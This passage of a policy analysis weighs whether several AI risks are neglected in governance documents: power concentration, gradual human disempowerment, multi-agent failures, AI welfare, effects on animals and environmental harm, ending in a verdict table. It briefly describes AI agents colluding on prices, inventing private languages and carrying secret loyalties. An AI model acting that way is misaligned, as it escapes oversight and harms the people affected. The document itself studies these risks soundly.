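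Of the five risks compared earlier, power concentration gets the fewest mentions in US federal documents relative to its expert ratings. Those ratings may be too low for people who mainly fear dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale treats permanent authoritarian rule as equivalent to a million deaths, although it might be closer to a hundred million. But some of the panel's reasoning was poor. One expert justified a severe rating by saying that the ten largest companies had roughly quadrupled their share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to 38% within five years. Their share was already more than a quarter in 2020, so it had grown by less than half.

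Not every measure marks the risk as neglected, since the state reports cover it at least as well as environmental harm. The federal count also leaves out competition law. That omission matters for the economic worry, but competition law would do little about a president who controls an army of obedient machines.

Like the largest AI companies, governments might lose from a remedy. A law against the misuse of AI by those in power would restrict the people who have to pass it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. These are plausible reasons to expect obstruction, but they aren't evidence that it happened. None of the studies discussed so far documents an official who dropped a measure against power concentration for fear of an AI company.

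Caution may also keep the numbers low, even if no one opposes the work. 80,000 Hours ranks the risk among the world's most pressing problems, but advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. For example, a law that let the government take over AI companies in an emergency might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for a president to do so.

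Funders have begun to take an interest in power concentration. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists ten priority areas, including secret loyalties in AI systems, AI-enabled mass surveillance, misuse of autonomous weapons, and the policies of leading AI companies. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered money, advice and practical help to people who wanted to reduce the risk of coups, even if they had no definite project. An organisation that makes such an offer probably has more money than its applicants can use, so a shortage of qualified people may now limit the field as much as a shortage of donors.

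The field working on power concentration is small. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other risks. It gives no separate figure for power concentration, but a field that its funders are still trying to start is unlikely to be among the larger ones.

This is strong evidence that US federal AI documents neglect power concentration, but weaker evidence that AI governance in general does. The evidence for deliberate obstruction is circumstantial.

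### Gradual loss of human agency

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their own societies without a coup, a rogue AI system or any sudden jump in what AI can do. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that these systems need people to do the work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Customers can buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their labour.

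If AI systems come to do most work better and more cheaply than people, the second reason disappears, and so does much of the first. A strike has little force if the employer can run the business without the strikers. Governments would also depend less on people, because most of their taxes would come from AI companies, and because automated security forces would have no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't need their taxes.

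Some remedies would move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a comfortable income. Nobody would be poor, but everyone would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. If the state later cut the payments, people couldn't put pressure on it by threatening to withhold either. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that people might grow richer throughout this process, so the usual economic statistics wouldn't show the problem.

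The argument has weak points. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. Labour's share of output has also survived a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. Mass unemployment could provoke a voter revolt long before governments stopped needing voters. The scenario requires people to lose influence so slowly or comfortably that they don't use what they have left to stop it.

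Olson's argument applies unusually well here. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions bears the whole disadvantage of being slower than its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of an economy that still needs people. The people who stand to lose are unorganised, and they are also today's satisfied customers. Some of them are even promoting the change. Kulveit and colleagues observe that some are already trying to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI.

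There is also nobody to blame for gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional, with no single AI agent behind it and no single defining event. A journalist who wants to write about it has no accident to describe and no culprit to name. The activist in Gary who wished that US Steel had put up a fight had a similar difficulty, though he knew which company to confront.

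Still, the measurements are poor evidence of neglect. The low count in the state reports may be partly due to their shorter lists, and the risk is not among the five least covered in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's larger collection.

The categories are a large part of the problem. The MIT definition of loss of agency is mainly about individuals who delegate decisions and come to feel disempowered, so a rule giving people the right to appeal to a human loan officer would count towards it. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe spans at least four categories: loss of agency, power concentration, inequality and worse jobs, and the devaluation of human effort. Federal documents seldom mention the devaluation of human effort, which is some evidence of neglect, but a document can discuss the devaluation of artists' work without addressing whether governments will still need their citizens.

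The lack of a remedy is probably the best explanation for whatever gap exists. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their proposals include measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions. Official statistics of this kind would help researchers, and would also let campaigners point to a number that gets worse every year. Safety tests are not much use here. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that much of the work would have to happen after companies release their systems, in managing how society adopts them and making sure people can still meet their needs.

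The idea is also recent. Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, and several other accounts of gradual disempowerment appeared that year. Funders are only starting to respond. In its call for proposals *Coordination and accountability*, Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, includes the question of how people can keep control as they delegate more to AI. One expert in the Delphi survey predicted that the risk would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years", even though those years may be the best time to prevent the worst outcomes. Nobody has yet measured attention to this scenario in a way that could test the prediction.

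### Multi-agent risk

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail into three kinds:

- Miscoordination, where agents want the same thing and still fail to achieve it. Two driverless cars that follow different conventions about who gives way could collide, although both are trying not to.
- Conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two countries' military systems might escalate a border incident that neither government wanted.
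- Collusion, where agents cooperate and should not, as when competing shops' pricing programs keep prices high.

They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely, such as private information, feedback loops, and networks in which an error spreads from one agent to the next. Several of these can cause harm even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. For example, if two owners have opposed interests, their obedient agents will work against each other. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that making each system safe is not enough.

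Testing is difficult because the danger comes from combinations of agents. Twenty companies with one agent each make 190 possible pairs, and no company controls both agents in any pair. Companies also have too little incentive to test. Suppose a harmful interaction between the agents of four companies would cost each company $3 million, and tests that would prevent it cost $5 million. The tests would save the four companies a net $7 million, but none of them would gain by paying for the tests alone. If customers and bystanders bear some of the harm, the companies have even less reason to pay.

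Novelty may explain the neglect of multi-agent risk better than the lack of an owner does. Hammond and colleagues say researchers have paid little attention to the risk because groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025 and because even a single agent presented many unsolved problems. Neither reason involves anybody's interests. Other sources also suggest the subject is too new for general frameworks to cover it yet. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes multi-agent risk as a category the MIT repository has introduced, so the label is fairly recent. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which compares one audit company's list of risks with other AI frameworks, found strong coverage of AI agents only in frameworks written specifically for agents.

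However, the problem is older than the label. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and rapid trading by automated systems made the fall worse. Regulators responded with rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. In 2020 economists showed in simulations that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Financial and competition authorities have worked on multi-agent problems for years under other names, so any collection of AI laws will miss some of that work. The 2010 crash also suggests that rules tend to come after an accident large enough to force regulators to act.

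Risks from groups of AI agents may be neglected because they are new or because they have no owner, and comparing research on two kinds of group could help show which. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* says that most groups of agents today work for a single person or company, and that groups deployed by several parties are only beginning to emerge. A company whose own team of agents fails will bear much of the harm, so it has a reason to study such teams. No company has the same reason to study how its agents interact with other parties' agents. If research on single-owner teams grows quickly over the next few years while research on mixed groups doesn't, the lack of an owner is the better explanation. If research on both grows at the same pace once the two kinds of group are equally common, novelty is the better explanation.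 The foundation expects market forces to solve some of these problems and others to "fall through the gaps".

A third possibility is that multi-agent risk gets little separate attention because it isn't a separate risk. One Delphi panellist called it "more a catalyst of other risks", and argued that ordinary precautions would help, since transparency would expose agents that invent a private language and controls on individual systems would prevent coordinated cyberattacks. That may be true of cyberattacks, but the argument is less convincing for price collusion, where each program can look well behaved on its own.

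The panel also disagreed about who should deal with the risk, and such disagreement can keep a risk neglected long after it has stopped being new. Saeri and colleagues use this as an example of a dispute that more data can't settle, because whether the companies that supply computing power should share responsibility depends on one's views on distant causes and legal liability.

The counts from federal documents, benchmarks and OpenAI's policy all suggest neglect, so the evidence for it is moderately strong. Novelty is the most likely cause so far, and the neglect will probably take longer to correct because no one is responsible for the risk.

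### AI welfare and effects on animals

If AI systems can suffer or have other interests of their own, people may be harming them by training, running or deleting them. Software is easy to copy, and Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can run millions of instances of one trained model. Even a slight harm to each instance could therefore add up to an enormous total.

AI welfare gets almost no attention in federal documents or in the frameworks behind the MIT list. Whether that is too little depends almost entirely on the probability that AI systems have interests, and the range of defensible answers is wider than for any other candidate. The Delphi panellist who thought the risk was almost certainly nothing put the chance of creating systems that can suffer at about one in a million. For someone who puts it at 1%, the expected harm is 10,000 times greater, and the risk deserves correspondingly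 more attention.

There is a good case for leaving attention where it is. If AI systems have no interests, money spent on protecting them helps nobody and could have gone to people and animals instead. Concern for AI systems could also do harm. One panellist thought AI systems were far more likely to imitate the signs people use to recognise consciousness, such as emotional language and an aversion to pain, than to be conscious. People might then trust such systems too much, or accept that a program rather than its maker should take the blame when something goes wrong. Another panellist expected little serious harm from this confusion before 2030, but thought catastrophically bad decisions were reasonably likely in the 2030s. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, similarly argued that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious.

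One can accept the opposing case without believing that current systems are conscious. Research into the question costs little compared with building AI, and if society waits for certainty, its economy may by then depend on billions of AI copies. A third panellist listed the neglect of AI welfare among their top three concerns, and feared that treating advanced AI purely as a tool would "normalize a profound moral catastrophe".

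The first argument is mainly against giving AI systems legal protection now, and the second is mainly for studying whether they need any. A person could consistently accept both, in which case a shortage of laws would be reasonable but a shortage of research would not. The confusion that worries the sceptics is also a reason to fund research, since better evidence would help correct false beliefs in either direction.

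Some of that research has started. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on AI welfare in 2024 and announced a research programme in April 2025. That August it gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the models it had released to the public and to interview them before retiring them. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit devoted to AI welfare, assessed one of Anthropic's models in 2025 and warned that a model's statements about its own experience are weak evidence. Longview and Macroscopic also have philanthropic programmes in this area.

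Olson's argument would not predict that a developer would lead this work, because developers would pay for most remedies. Anthropic's programme shows that a developer can still give such a risk some attention. But its measures so far cost little, and letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation doesn't threaten anyone's revenue. A finding that a profitable form of training causes suffering would test the company's commitment much more, and outsiders would have to rely on the company to report it.

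AI welfare clearly gets little attention, but without a usable severity rating nobody can show that it gets too little.

Animals are in a similar position to AI systems, except that few people doubt that a pig or a hen can suffer, so the doubt that might justify ignoring AI welfare doesn't apply to them. Farms use AI to monitor animals, which could help farmers notice illness earlier or keep more animals in less space. Driverless cars will have to decide how hard to brake for a fox. The MIT list has no category for animals, so a count based on it would show no attention to them even if the subject were widely discussed. Unlike AI systems, animals have established charities that could take up the issue. There are no measurements of attention or severity from which to judge the size of the gap.

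### Environmental harm

AI data centres use electricity and water, and making their chips takes energy and raw materials. The 17% chance of catastrophe that PPC Land reports from the Delphi survey is surprisingly high for a harm that builds up slowly, but a gradual harm can reach a financial threshold without any single disaster. If AI used an extra 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and each megawatt-hour released 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it would add 120 million tonnes of emissions a year. At $190 of climate damage per tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 figure, the damage would be $22.8 billion a year, or $114 billion over five years. That is above the survey's $100 billion threshold for catastrophic financial loss, though the threshold referred to direct losses, and an expert might reasonably have left climate damage out.

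Some panelists may also have rated the state of the planet rather than AI's contribution to it. One expert who named environmental harm as a top concern wrote that the risk was already severe without AI and that AI adds a significant portion, while another expected the harm to stay minor or moderate in companies that manage their energy use well. With only 34 raters, a few who rated the planet's overall condition could have moved the average noticeably.

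Environmental harm has many organised campaigners but is still a gap in federal documents, so a missing constituency doesn't explain every gap. Local groups have opposed data centres with great success at the ballot box. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered €2 million in 2026, in grants of up to €150,000, to organisations that want to change how people think about AI. Its three subjects were data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

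So a constituency isn't sufficient to get a risk into federal AI documents. One possible reply is that the campaigners work elsewhere. A town council decides whether a company can build a data centre, and a state commission often decides who pays for the new power lines, so residents who want to stop a project will go to those bodies rather than to Congress. This is probably right, but it also makes the constituency explanation harder to refute, because someone can explain any missing coverage by saying that the constituency was active somewhere else. The reply is useful only if it predicts where the attention will be found. In this case, the number of planning disputes and electricity price cases should rise steeply in places with many new data centres, and much less elsewhere.

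The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may instead depend on how mature a topic is, whether legal or technical tools exist for it, and how directly it matches established regulatory concepts. None of these obviously explains the low coverage of environmental harm, since environmental law is older and better developed than most AI policy. That maturity may even be why coverage is low, because officials who already have permits, emissions limits and inspectors have little need to mention the environment again in a document about AI. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* found a similar division between subjects, with strong coverage of environmental impact mainly in frameworks that explicitly address sustainability.

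The low count is harmless if older laws deal with the problem. Those laws may not deal with it fully, because a permit for one building does not limit the whole industry's electricity use. The case for neglect is therefore weaker than for power concentration.

### Verdicts

The last two columns give separate judgements, because the evidence that a risk gets too little attention is often better than the evidence about why.

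| Risk | Evidence of neglect | Likeliest cause | Confidence that it is neglected | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Few federal documents for its severity, on every yardstick tried | Potential losers have money and office; some advocates urge caution | High for US federal documents, moderate elsewhere | Low |
| Multi-agent risk | Few federal documents even for a low estimate of severity; absent from six major benchmarks and not requested in OpenAI's policy | Novelty, prolonged by the lack of an owner | Moderate | Moderate |
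| Gradual loss of human agency | One state report in 18; few federal documents on the devaluation of human effort | No known remedy and nobody to blame | Low to moderate | Low |
| AI welfare | Almost no coverage, but no usable severity rating | Doubt that AI systems have interests; possible victims who cannot organise | Cannot be judged yet | Low |
| Effects on animals | No category on the MIT list and no severity rating | People who write lists of AI risks think mainly of harm to humans | Cannot be judged yet | Low |
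| Environmental harm | Few federal documents for its chance of catastrophe | Older laws and local bodies deal with much of it | Low | Moderate |
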